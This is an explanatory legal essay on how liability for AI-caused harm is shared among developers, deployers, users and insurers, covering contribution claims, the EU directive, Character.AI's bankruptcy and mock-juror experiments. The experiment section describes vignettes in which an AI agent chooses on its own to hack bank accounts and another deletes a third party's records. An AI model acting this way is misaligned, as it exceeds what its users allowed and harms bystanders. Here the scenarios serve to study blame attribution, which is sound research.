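Under a threshold rule, a small change in the verdict can greatly change what the patient collects. The hospital only just reaches Pennsylvania's 60 percent threshold. If the jury had moved one percentage point of fault from the hospital to the developer, the patient would collect $690,000 instead of $1,000,000. A threshold also fails when the party with the largest share of fault is insolvent. If the hospital had gone bankrupt instead of the developer, no solvent party would be above 50 percent, and the patient would collect only $400,000.

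California divides the loss by type. Defendants there are jointly liable for economic losses, such as lost wages and medical bills, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If the triage patient's loss were $600,000 of the first kind and $400,000 of the second, the patient would collect all of the first and 70 percent of the second, or $880,000. (California also limits awards for pain and suffering against health providers, which this sum ignores.)

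*Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987) is the best-known illustration of the argument against joint liability. A woman was hurt on a go-kart ride when her fiancé rammed her car. The jury put 85 percent of the fault on him, 14 percent on her and 1 percent on Disney, and the Florida Supreme Court made Disney pay 86 percent of her damages. Florida's legislature later abolished the rule that produced this result.

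Defenders of joint liability can reply that Disney's carelessness was still a cause of the whole injury, so if the fiancé does not pay, Disney should bear the loss rather than the person it helped to injure. That argument is strongest when the claimant was blameless, like the triage patient.

Another reason to make the hospital bear the risk of paying the developer's share is that it will then check the developer's finances and insurance before buying its tool. The dataset builder has much less opportunity to make such checks, since it may not know which hospitals will use the tool or whether they can pay. Reallocation at least stops a patient from making the dataset builder pay the developer's entire share.

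### Contribution claims

A defendant can normally claim contribution only if it has paid more than its share, and only from somebody who was also liable for the same harm. A hospital that has compensated a patient could not claim contribution from a software consultant who advised it badly but was not liable to the patient, though it might sue the consultant for breach of contract.

An early settlement can also defeat the claim. Suppose the dataset builder settles with the patient for $40,000. Many American states protect a party that settles in good faith from later contribution claims. In a state that subtracts only the settlement from the damages, the hospital would then bear the remaining $60,000.

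If the developer is insolvent, the hospital recovers only the same share of its contribution claim as other unsecured creditors do. If they get 10 cents on the dollar, the hospital recovers $30,000 of the $300,000.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

The company behind Character.AI, the app in the *Garcia* case, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 allows a company to keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business under court supervision. The court notice reproduced in the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) gives the filing date and states the company's wish to sell substantially all its assets "free and clear" of claims. A buyer on those terms generally does not inherit the lawsuits, so claimants have to look to the sale proceeds instead.

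In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on high costs as well as "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million, and Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a republished CNN report, puts its assets at between $50 million and $100 million.

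The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names two winning bidders. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the app, its brand and its models. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims the company holds. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

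The bids total slightly more than the lowest possible figure for the debts, but injured users may still not receive full compensation. Secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are paid first, and nobody has valued the remaining injury claims.

#### Settled and open claims

Egypt Independent reports that the January settlement covered five family cases, including Garcia's. Its terms were undisclosed when Fortune (2026) described it. The bankruptcy poses little risk to a family that received its money in the spring, but one still waiting for an instalment from Character.AI would usually have to claim alongside the other creditors, unless Google had also promised to pay it.

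The News International reports that other private lawsuits and state investigations remain open. The bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company, which has requested an order restating that the halt applies worldwide (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*). State regulators can generally continue enforcement actions but cannot collect money judgments outside the bankruptcy.

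Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of state attorneys general warned the court about unresolved safety and privacy problems. *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 40 states and the District of Columbia had objected to the bidding rules by early November. A minor identified as A.D. also filed a statement. The judge approved revised rules after the company removed a paragraph that treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale.

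The people at greatest risk are probably those who have not sued yet. The company does not consider its roughly 163 million current and past users to be creditors, and planned to tell them about the bankruptcy case through its blog and app rather than by mail or email. It is right about nearly all of them, but American bankruptcy law recognises disputed claims and claims of unknown value. A teenager whom the app injured may therefore be a creditor without knowing it, and could miss the deadline for claiming.

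#### Google and other co-defendants

The automatic halt on lawsuits normally protects only the bankrupt company. A family with an open case can therefore continue against Google or the app's founders if they are also defendants. Courts sometimes extend the halt to a co-defendant that could claim reimbursement directly from the bankrupt company, for example under an indemnity, as a federal appeals court did in *A.H. Robins v. Piccinin* (1986).

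Google also cannot use Character.AI's bankruptcy to escape claims by families who do not agree to release it. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a drug company's bankruptcy plan could not release the company's owners, who had not filed for bankruptcy themselves, from claims without the claimants' consent.

A co-defendant in Google's position has a weak contribution claim against a bankrupt defendant. The Bankruptcy Code disallows contribution claims that are still contingent, which usually means the co-defendant has not yet paid the injured person. Even after paying, the co-defendant would be only an unsecured creditor.

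The payment rule heavily affects how much an injured family can collect from a solvent co-defendant. In a hypothetical case, a jury assigns 70 percent of a $10 million loss to a bankrupt chatbot company and 30 percent to a wealthy technology supplier. The bankrupt company pays its creditors 20 cents on the dollar. Under several liability, the family collects $3 million from the supplier and $1.4 million from the bankruptcy, for a total of $4.4 million. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect all $10 million from the supplier, which may eventually recover $1.4 million from the bankruptcy.

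*Garcia* was a Florida case, so the first of these results would have been more likely had it gone to trial. But under the third Restatement, people who act in concert are jointly liable for one another's shares, even in a state that otherwise uses several liability. Families in other cases therefore have a financial reason to pursue claims like the one in *Garcia* that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing. Such claims are harder to prove than negligence, however, and a state's statute may not recognise the exception for acting in concert.

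### Who is liable under the EU's directive

For defective products, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive spreads the risk of insolvency by making several businesses liable to the injured person. Under Article 8, these include the manufacturer of the product and the manufacturer of any defective component that made it defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are also liable. If there is neither, a company that stores and ships the product can be liable. A distributor becomes liable if the injured person asks it to identify one of these businesses, or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces.

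Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. A change is substantial if product safety law classes it that way. If safety law sets no test, a change is substantial when it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that was not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The triage hospital's change of the setting from 50 to 60 is probably not substantial, because the developer supplied the setting. A hospital that retrained the tool on its own patients might well become a manufacturer.

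The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part its change did not affect. If the original manufacturer and the modifier each introduced a different defect into the tool, both could be liable.

Under Article 12, businesses that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. If the triage developer were an insolvent American company with a solvent Irish importer, the patient could collect the full loss from the importer. The patient might also be able to collect from the dataset builder if a court treated its labels as a component.

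This list leaves out volunteers who publish free open-source code outside any commercial activity. They have not placed a product on the market, so an injured person cannot claim against them under the directive. A company that builds the code into a commercial product is liable for its defects, but if that company cannot pay, the injured person cannot turn to the volunteer instead.

Article 13 of the directive prevents a manufacturer from reducing its liability by pointing to a third party's mistake. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce or remove the manufacturer's liability. The developer would therefore owe the triage patient the whole $1,000,000 even though the hospital and the clinician were also careless. In Florida, it could have paid only its own share.

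Under Article 14, a business that has paid can seek recourse from the other businesses liable under Article 8, according to national law. The hospital is not one of them unless it has become a manufacturer, so a developer that wants the hospital to share the cost must rely on ordinary national contribution rules.

Article 12 protects small software suppliers. The manufacturer of the finished product cannot seek recourse from the maker of a defective software component if that maker was a small enterprise when it released the software and the manufacturer waived the right in their contract. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million, counting related companies. The waiver does not bind the injured person, who can still sue the small supplier for full compensation. If the manufacturer is insolvent, the waiver also does not help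 a supplier that has paid the injured person, because the supplier has nobody to recover the money from. A dataset builder might not qualify for the protection, because a set of labels is not obviously software.

If every liable business is insolvent or no longer exists, Article 8 allows member states to compensate victims through a national scheme, preferably one that does not use public money. It does not require them to create one.

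### Contracts between suppliers and customers

Nguyen and colleagues treat the division of losses between an AI system's developer and its deployer mainly as a matter of contract, since both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate in advance who will bear a loss. That is reasonable for a bank buying a custom system, but a small clinic that accepts a model provider's standard terms online has not negotiated.

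Those standard terms protect the customer against some claims, but not the most serious ones for a hospital. In its 2025 terms for business customers, OpenAI promises to indemnify them against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, but makes no similar promise for a patient's injury. The customer must indemnify OpenAI against claims about applications that the customer builds with the service. Except for these indemnities, each side's liability is generally capped at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms are broadly similar, with an indemnity for intellectual property claims and a cap based on a year's fees.

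Suppose the triage hospital had built its tool on such a service for $50,000 a year, and a jury assigned 30 percent of the $1,000,000 loss to the model's developer. The hospital pays the patient in full and seeks $300,000 from the developer. If the cap covers contribution claims, the hospital recovers only $50,000, even though the developer is solvent. If the patient instead sued the developer and collected the $300,000, the developer could try to recover that sum from the hospital under the indemnity for customer applications. The cap would not limit that claim, so the hospital might pay both shares.

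The hospital could dispute this by arguing that the model rather than the application caused the injury, or that the developer was grossly negligent. American courts often refuse to let a party use an indemnity to shift the cost of its own negligence unless the contract clearly shows that intention. Two businesses can usually make this bargain if the wording is clear enough, except for the kind of discrimination claim for which Colorado voids some indemnities.

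None of this binds the patient, who signed no contract with the developer. In the English case *Thompson v T Lohan* (1987), for example, a company hired out an excavator with its driver, whose negligence killed a man. English law forbids a business to exclude liability for negligently causing death, but the Court of Appeal allowed the company to pass the cost to its customer under their contract. This did not affect the widow's right to compensation.

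People who use a chatbot directly have a contract with the provider. OpenAI's consumer terms cap its liability at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For someone paying $20 a month, that is $240. A court may refuse to enforce such a cap after a serious injury. In *Tunkl v Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court struck down a release from negligence liability that a hospital had required a patient to sign. In the EU, Article 15 of the directive bars a manufacturer from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person under product liability law.

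An indemnity also protects its holder only if the company that gave it can pay. Even if the triage developer had promised to cover every claim against the hospital, its insolvency would make that promise almost worthless.

### Insurers' AI exclusions

If the developer has insurance that covers the patient's $300,000, the money is available even though the company has failed. Under Britain's Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010, the patient could claim directly from the insurer. The insurer can normally rely on the same limits and exclusions as it could against the developer, so the amount the patient recovers may depend as much on the policy's wording as on the verdict.

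Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their cover. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. A chatbot that advised patients would clearly meet this definition. The triage tool produces only a risk score, so an insurer would have to argue that the score is a "response".

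In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies covering company directors and professional mistakes. It applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, so it would apply to a risk score as well as a chatbot. A developer with this kind of exclusion in its professional liability policy could be paying premiums for a policy that does not cover its main business.

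The triage hospital would claim first on its medical malpractice policy, because general liability policies usually exclude professional services. If the malpractice policy has no AI exclusion, the insurer may also have to pay the uninsured developer's share, at least where liability is joint. Malpractice insurers then have reason to ask which tools a hospital uses and whether the suppliers of those tools are insured.

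Other insurers have started to sell the cover that these exclusions remove. In 2025, Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, launched a policy with Lloyd's of London insurers that covers legal claims when a tool performs worse than it did at the outset. A chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95 to 85 percent could qualify. Such a policy might cover the developer's untested update, which produced a score 12 points lower than the earlier version would have given. It would be less likely to cover the mislabelled data, because that fault was already present when the insurer measured the tool's starting performance.

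## How jurors and the public divide the blame

Insurance and the rules on who pays both start from each party's percentage of fault, and in American civil trials jurors usually set those percentages. Judges instruct them on the law, but jurors also bring ordinary ideas about who deserves blame. If people tend to blame the user of an AI system more readily than the company behind it, that tendency affects what each pays. It matters less in England, where judges decide nearly all negligence claims without a jury and have to give reasons.

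### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system as a whole fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had limited control over it. The title compares these operators, who shield the technology from blame, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The managers had also kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the pipe that set off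 the accident.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes Elish's explanation of the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Certification covered the autopilot but not how pilots and automation interact. The autopilot had not failed by the standards of its certification, which left the pilot as the only part of the system that could have malfunctioned. A hospital could create the same gap by giving qualified doctors a tool that its developer had tested for accuracy, if nobody had tested how often doctors notice the tool's mistakes.

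Porter and colleagues treat the moral crumple zone as the moral counterpart of the liability sink. They suggest asking, before blaming an operator for the outcome, whether the role demanded too much of one person or gave that person conflicting duties.

Elish's cases show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. The operators in them did make mistakes, as did the safety driver in the Uber crash in Tempe, which Elish also discusses. To find out whether people blame humans more than machines, researchers need to vary who made the mistake and keep the rest of the story the same.

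### Experiments with drivers and automated cars

Awad and Levine (2020) gave participants stories about a car that kills a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. When the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved, the backup scored about 80 and the main driver about 20. Which of them was human made no reliable difference.

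The results changed when both drivers made a mistake, the main driver by heading for the pedestrian and the backup by failing to step in. In each of the first two studies, the human scored about 17 points more than the machine. The machine scored 68 when it filled both roles, 57 when a human was its backup, and 53 when it was the backup to a human, although it behaved the same way each time.

This supports Elish's idea, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The largest study, with 2,000 participants, found a gap of only 2.6 points between human and machine. A gap that small would usually be less than the ordinary disagreement between juries, whereas a gap of 17 points could change who pays most of an award.

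Other experiments found the opposite. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) ran two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, in which a single driver, either a person or a machine, made a mistake and crashed. Participants blamed the machine more, although the larger study was inconclusive for simple driving situations. They also thought the machine was more likely to make a mistake, so high expectations do not explain the extra blame. *Humans, machines, and double standards* similarly found that people judged human drivers' choices in accident dilemmas more morally permissible than those of autonomous vehicles.

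These findings can be reconciled because the stories that Franklin and colleagues used had no second driver who could have prevented the crash. People may judge a machine more harshly when it acts alone than when a human could have intervened. Lawsuits over AI harms usually involve such a human, so the experiments with two drivers are the better guide to them.

People also seem reluctant to excuse a driver who had little chance of intervening. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants accepted that the driver's awareness and ability to take over had deteriorated, in some stories only because the driver's mind had wandered, but they still put most of the blame on the driver. This is a problem for claimants who argue that a product lulled its user into inattention, though such claims can still succeed, as the verdict against Tesla in *Benavides* shows.

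### An AI system that hacks a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies about AI agents, with British and American participants recruited through the website Prolific. In the basic story, a user asks a general-purpose AI system to "generate money quickly", and it decides to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the losses, deserved blame and could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party. The ratings did not have to add up to 100, so participants could give several parties high scores.

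In the first study, 50 participants gave the AI 80 for cause and 78 for blame, and the user 42 for cause and 45 for blame. The second study, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the AI had low agency, the user told it to hack the bank. With medium agency, the user asked for money and the AI chose the method. With high agency, the user only mentioned wanting funds for a political campaign, and the AI decided both to seek money and to steal it.

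Another 160 people read versions with the roles swapped, in which an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. A further 159 read versions that included the AI's developer.

| Story | Human: cause, blame | AI: cause, blame | Developer: cause, blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low agency: user orders the hack | 82, 87 | 62, 47 | – |
| Medium agency: user asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 51, 50 | 80, 74 | – |
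| High agency: AI chooses both goal and method | 48, 49 | 78, 73 | – |
| Roles swapped: AI orders the hack, person does it | 84, 87 | 56, 57 | – |
| Roles swapped: AI asks for money, person chooses to hack | 93, 94 | 27, 26 | – |
| Low agency, with developer | 86, 88 | 54, 49 | 78, 78 |
| Medium agency, with developer | 38, 36 | 73, 68 | 82, 82 |

When only one party chose to hack, participants mainly blamed that party, but they blamed a human more than an AI for the same conduct. A person who independently chose to hack scored 93 for cause, while an AI that did so scored 80. The vague request for money scored 51 when it came from a person and 27 when it came from an AI. When one party ordered the hack and the other carried it out, the human scored higher in both roles.

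The user in the high-agency story still scored 48 for cause and 49 for blame, even though he had only talked about his plans. A court would be unlikely to find such talk careless.

#### Adding the developer

In the low-agency story, the developer knew from testing that its system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the medium-agency story, the developer had not done adequate security tests. Participants thought the losses were much more foreseeable to the developer that knew about the danger (81 against 62), but they did not blame that developer more. A court would normally treat a knowing release as worse. The comparison is imperfect because the user was malicious in one story and harmless in the other.

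Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding the developer reduced the responsibility people attributed to the user but not to the AI. With medium agency, the user's cause rating fell from 51 to 38 and their blame rating from 50 to 36, while the AI's ratings fell by smaller amounts that were not statistically significant. With low agency, cause and blame ratings did not change significantly for either the user or the AI.

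This conclusion needs some caution. With medium agency, the user's score did not fall significantly more than the AI's. The stories also differed in other ways. The one that included the developer omitted the political campaign and had the user go grocery shopping while the AI worked unsupervised. The first study's story had no campaign either, and its user scored 42 for cause, only about 4 points higher than the user in the story with the developer. But leaving the AI unsupervised should have made the user look worse, which could have hidden part of the developer's effect.

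#### Splitting the AI into two parts

The last study, with 160 participants, divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and an agentic tool that carried it out. With medium agency, participants rated the tool 78 for cause and the language model 69, with a similar gap for blame. With low agency, the difference was not significant. If separate companies had supplied the two parts, jurors with the same tendency might assign too much responsibility to the tool's supplier because its software performed the last step.

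The user scored only 25 for cause in the medium-agency version, even though that version had no developer. Naming any additional contributor may therefore reduce the responsibility assigned to the user, although this version also left out the campaign.

None of these scores is a finding of factual causation. In the low-agency story with the developer, participants rated how likely the losses would have been without the user, and the average was 59 out of 100. Under the but-for test, that would suggest the user was not a cause, yet participants gave him the highest score for cause, 86. They evidently considered how badly he had behaved when they judged cause.

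### Where the AI system's share goes

Nguyen and colleagues (November 2026) studied what happens to the blame that jurors would give an AI system if the law allowed it. They registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data from 199 Americans on Prolific, who acted as mock jurors. Each judged two of four fictional lawsuits, which produced 398 sets of percentages. The victim loses $100,000 in each lawsuit:

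- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan clones an influencer's voice with an AI tool and other software. A scammer finds the recordings and uses one to extract a ransom from her husband.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man gives a friend an AI-written diet and adds his own advice to fast. The friend, who has a kidney condition, ignores the AI's warning to see a doctor.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system. The company trains the system on it, strangers extract long passages, and the publisher cancels the book.
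- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deletes another business's records from the server they share.

The participants first learned to look for foreseeable harm, but-for causation and a lack of care. In phase 1, they divided fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company behind it. Before phase 2, they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and they divided the fault again without it. In phase 3, they learned how the fault percentages would affect payment and answered again.

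In phase 1, 190 participants passed the attention checks in both lawsuits, and 69 of them (36 percent) assigned the AI system some fault in at least one. Participants blamed the AI much more often in the manuscript and data cases (40 and 37 percent of answers) than in the kidnapping and diet cases (16 and 10 percent), where the company had not contributed to the harm. People who attributed more planning, self-control or feeling to AI were hardly more likely to blame it. One participant assigned 65 percent of the fault to the AI that deleted the records and saw no reason to blame the company separately. It is hard to predict who would bear that 65 percent if such a juror sat in a real trial.

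#### Measuring the leak

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that moves from the AI system to the victim or user. If the company should answer for everything its system did, it should take over the whole of the AI's share. Leakage is then

ΔV + ΔU = a − ΔD

where a is the AI system's share in phase 1, and ΔV, ΔU and ΔD are the changes in the shares of the victim, the user and the company between phases 1 and 2. One juror's answers in the manuscript case show how this works.

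| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the company took over the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If the other shares grew in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
| Phase 2 | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The victim gained 15 points and the user 10, so the leakage was 25 points. Removing the AI system lowered the company's share, and the author's maximum compensation fell from $90,000 to $75,000.

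Another juror started from the same figures but ended with 12 percent for the victim, 47 for the company and 41 for the user. This juror had only scaled up the original shares to fill the gap, but the formula still counts 8 points of leakage. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also used a proportional measure, which multiplies each remaining party's share by 100/(100 − a) and counts only what the victim and user receive beyond that. By this measure, leakage was zero for this juror and about 17 points for the one in the table.

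Ignoring very small changes, blame leaked in 71 (73 percent) of the 97 answers that had given the AI system some fault. It went to the user alone in 31 answers, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, which cannot be calculated when the AI system received all the fault, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27 percent).

The lower figure is better evidence that jurors become harsher toward the user or victim. The higher one depends on the view that the company should bear all of the AI's fault, which is a policy choice. Even the lower figure may partly reflect jurors simply changing their minds, because Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI system on the list both times.

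The jurors agreed more on the order of fault than on the amounts. They had answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. In phase 2, a party with more of these features received at least as much fault as a party with fewer in 84 percent of comparisons. But two parties with the same features received shares within 10 points of each other only 37 percent of the time. That fits the wide disagreement between the judges in *Jackson v Murray*.

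### Whether jurors adjust fault to control payment

For phase 3, Nguyen and colleagues randomly assigned two-thirds of the participants to learn a rule with a threshold, such as one that gives a victim nothing at 50 percent fault. The others learned rules without thresholds. Under a threshold rule, a juror who felt sorry for the victim could greatly increase the payment by slightly lowering the victim's percentage of fault.

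Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold after the juror learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 in the other group. Across all four threshold rules, learning the rule raised the chance of a result on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), but no single rule had a statistically significant effect. Some of the crossings look deliberate. One juror raised the company's share from 10 percent to exactly 51, and another lowered the victim's from 50 to 49. The jurors who explained a crossing talked about the facts and did not mention the money.

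The evidence is strongest for joint and several liability. In 58 answers, the juror had assigned the company no fault before learning that rule, and assigning it 1 percent would have made it liable for the whole award. Only two jurors then assigned it any. The test was much weaker for the rule that bars a victim with any fault from recovering damages, because fewer than a quarter of the answers were close enough to the threshold.

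Real juries may be more strategic. Best and Donohue (2012), cited by Nguyen and colleagues, compared actual verdicts and found that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on a victim in states where doing so ends the claim. Differences between the states' cases could explain this, but real jurors also know that their verdict determines whether an injured person is compensated.

### What courts could change

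Trials differ from these experiments in ways that could strengthen or weaken the patterns. The participants read short stories with undisputed facts and answered alone. Real jurors hear witnesses and argue with each other, which might correct one person's odd reasoning or spread it. The mock jurors also all had a university degree, unlike many real jurors.

Nguyen and colleagues treated the developer and deployer as one company, so we can't determine from their results which of the two would receive the AI's share when they are separate. In the triage example, suppose jurors want to give the tool 20 percent, the dataset builder 8, the developer 24, the hospital 32 and the clinician 16. Because the hospital also pays the clinician's share, it owes $480,000 if the tool's share goes to the developer and $680,000 if it goes to the hospital or the clinician.

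Judges could tell jurors at the start of the trial that an AI system cannot bear fault, and that its behaviour is evidence about the people and companies that built, configured and used it. This could plausibly make jurors less likely to decide early that "the AI did it" and then have to reassign the blame during deliberations, but nobody has shown that it works. Researchers could test the instruction by giving it to half of a group of mock jurors before they hear the facts.

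Before asking for percentages, the verdict form could also ask what each party should have done and whether that party could have prevented the harm. Mock jurors ranked the parties fairly consistently on such questions. For the person nearest the accident, the form should ask what a careful person could realistically have noticed and done in the time available. Evidence of an impaired ability to react did not by itself reduce the blame participants put on drivers, so the judge may need to tell jurors that it can reduce a person's share.

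Courts also have to decide whether to tell jurors how the percentages they assign affect payment. The small effect in phase 3 weakens the argument for withholding this, at least for joint and several liability. Jurors who aren't told the rule may guess, and a juror who wrongly assumes the victim will collect everything from the company has no reason to worry about whether the user can pay.

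## Which parties should carry more of the responsibility

Juries and judges mostly divide responsibility case by case, after someone has been hurt. Reformers want to set more of the division in advance, for example by making developers pay without proof of fault or by excusing ordinary users. Some mainly want to prevent injuries and others want the loss to fall on whoever deserves to bear it, and a rule that does well at one goal can do badly at the other.

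### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on the party that can avoid it most cheaply. That party can compare the price of a precaution with the damages it would otherwise pay, and will take the precaution if it costs less.

Suppose an AI tool will injure 100 people, each of whom loses $100,000, for a total of $10 million. The developer can spend $2 million on a fix that would prevent 50 of the injuries, or $5 million of harm, and nobody else can prevent them for less. A good liability rule should therefore lead the developer to pay for the fix. Whether the developer pays depends on the rule and on its share of the damages.

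| Rule | Developer's cost without the fix | Developer's cost with the fix | Does it act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, 30% share | $3 million | $3.5 million | No |
| Strict liability, 40% share | $4 million | $4 million | Indifferent |
| Strict liability, whole loss | $10 million | $7 million | Yes |
| Negligence, 30% share, carelessness always detected | $3 million | $2 million | Yes |
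| Negligence, 30% share, carelessness detected half the time | $1.5 million | $2 million | No |

With a 30 percent share under strict liability, the developer pays the full $2 million for the fix but saves only $1.5 million, its share of the $5 million. It would need a 40 percent share to break even. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing, so spending $2 million on the fix can save it from paying $3 million. It will make the fix only if it expects courts to detect a failure to do so at least two-thirds of the time.

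The negligence figures also assume that a careless developer pays towards all 100 injuries, although the fix would have prevented only 50. If courts applied the but-for test accurately, the developer would owe 30 percent of $5 million and would again choose not to make the fix. If nobody could tell which 50 people the fix would have saved, each claimant's probability of causation would be 50 percent, and the civil standard requires more than that. Negligence therefore works better than strict liability here only if courts are fairly lenient about causation.

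The cheapest avoider can also be a party other than the developer. If a hospital could prevent the same 50 injuries by paying nurses $500,000 to recheck low scores, making the developer bear the whole loss might lead it to spend $2 million on a fix when the rechecks would have been enough.

### Strict liability for developers

Making developers pay for every injury gives them a reason to consider precautions that no judge would think to ask about, including releasing the product later or to fewer customers. It also spares claimants an expensive argument about how a careful laboratory would have behaved.

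A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, would make developers of the most capable models strictly liable for catastrophic harms. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. According to the institute's summary, the bill would also void contracts that require someone else to cover the developer's liability. The bill would not help the triage patient, whose injury was serious but not catastrophic.

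The group's other model bill covers more ordinary harm by treating these models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party has substantially altered the model. According to Future of Life Institute material, developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, with shares based on each one's actual contribution. This sharing rule is fair, but it can weaken a developer's incentive to fix faults. A developer that expects to bear a 30 percent share leaves the fault alone, as the first row of the table shows.

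Critics also worry that strict liability would lead developers to abandon useful products. Pearson, in *Whodunit?*, argues that it would discourage development, and that fault is hard to find in systems assembled from many firms' components. He also rejects a compromise from the legal writer Hilyard Nichols, who would treat a model like a pet dog and make its developer strictly liable only after a first harmful incident. Developers may not be able to predict a chatbot's later harms from its first one, as an owner can with a dog that bites. For example, an invented court case may give no sign that the chatbot will also give bad advice about epilepsy drugs.

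### Negligence for every party, or employer-style liability for deployers

One advantage of applying negligence to everyone is that it reaches whoever could have acted. In the triage example, it covers the untested update, the raised threshold and the unread chart. Strict liability for the developer, by contrast, gives the hospital no new reason to be careful. A discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would place a duty of care on both developers and deployers (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators also want a duty of care for AI firms, in a draft that would override state AI laws.

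The burden falls on claimants, who must find out what each party did and prove what it should have done. Some will recover nothing because nobody was careless. In the worked example, the developer that pays for the fix owes nothing to the 50 people its product still injures.

Employer-style liability would make a deployer responsible for its AI system as it is for its staff. If a nurse had carelessly scored the triage patient at 46, the hospital would have had to pay, and it seems odd for the hospital to owe less because it bought software to do the nurse's job. In a state with several liability, this rule could raise the hospital's payment from $600,000 to the full $1,000,000. The hospital would then have to recover what it could from the developer and the dataset builder.

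An employer can retrain or dismiss a nurse, but a small clinic cannot retrain a model it rents. Pearson makes this objection for individual users, who have much less control over a chatbot than a company like Google does. The objection is weaker for a large hospital, which can test a tool before buying it and switch it off later. Courts would also need a standard for judging the software. If they compared each output with a careful nurse's work, they could discourage hospitals from using a safer tool, because software can make mistakes that no nurse would make and still make far fewer overall.

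### A negligence shield for users

Pearson wants to protect the end user from liability for an AI system's wrong unless the user was at least reckless, meaning that the user thought of the danger and ignored it. He gives the example of an elderly blogger who unknowingly publishes a defamatory story that an AI system invented. The claimant could overcome the shield by proving any one of the following:

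- The user had technical expertise in AI.
- The same model had already done something similar under the user's supervision.
- The user deliberately chose a model that was obviously designed to be dangerous.

Pearson would move liability for the user's careless mistakes to the developer or, if a different company sold the model, to that company. He argues that a user worried about liability would avoid many harmless uses, whereas a developer knows which prompts cause trouble and can block only those. He describes both the developer and the seller as the "cheapest avoider", the developer because it controls the model and the seller because it can train users, but he does not explain why the seller should always be the one liable when they are different companies.

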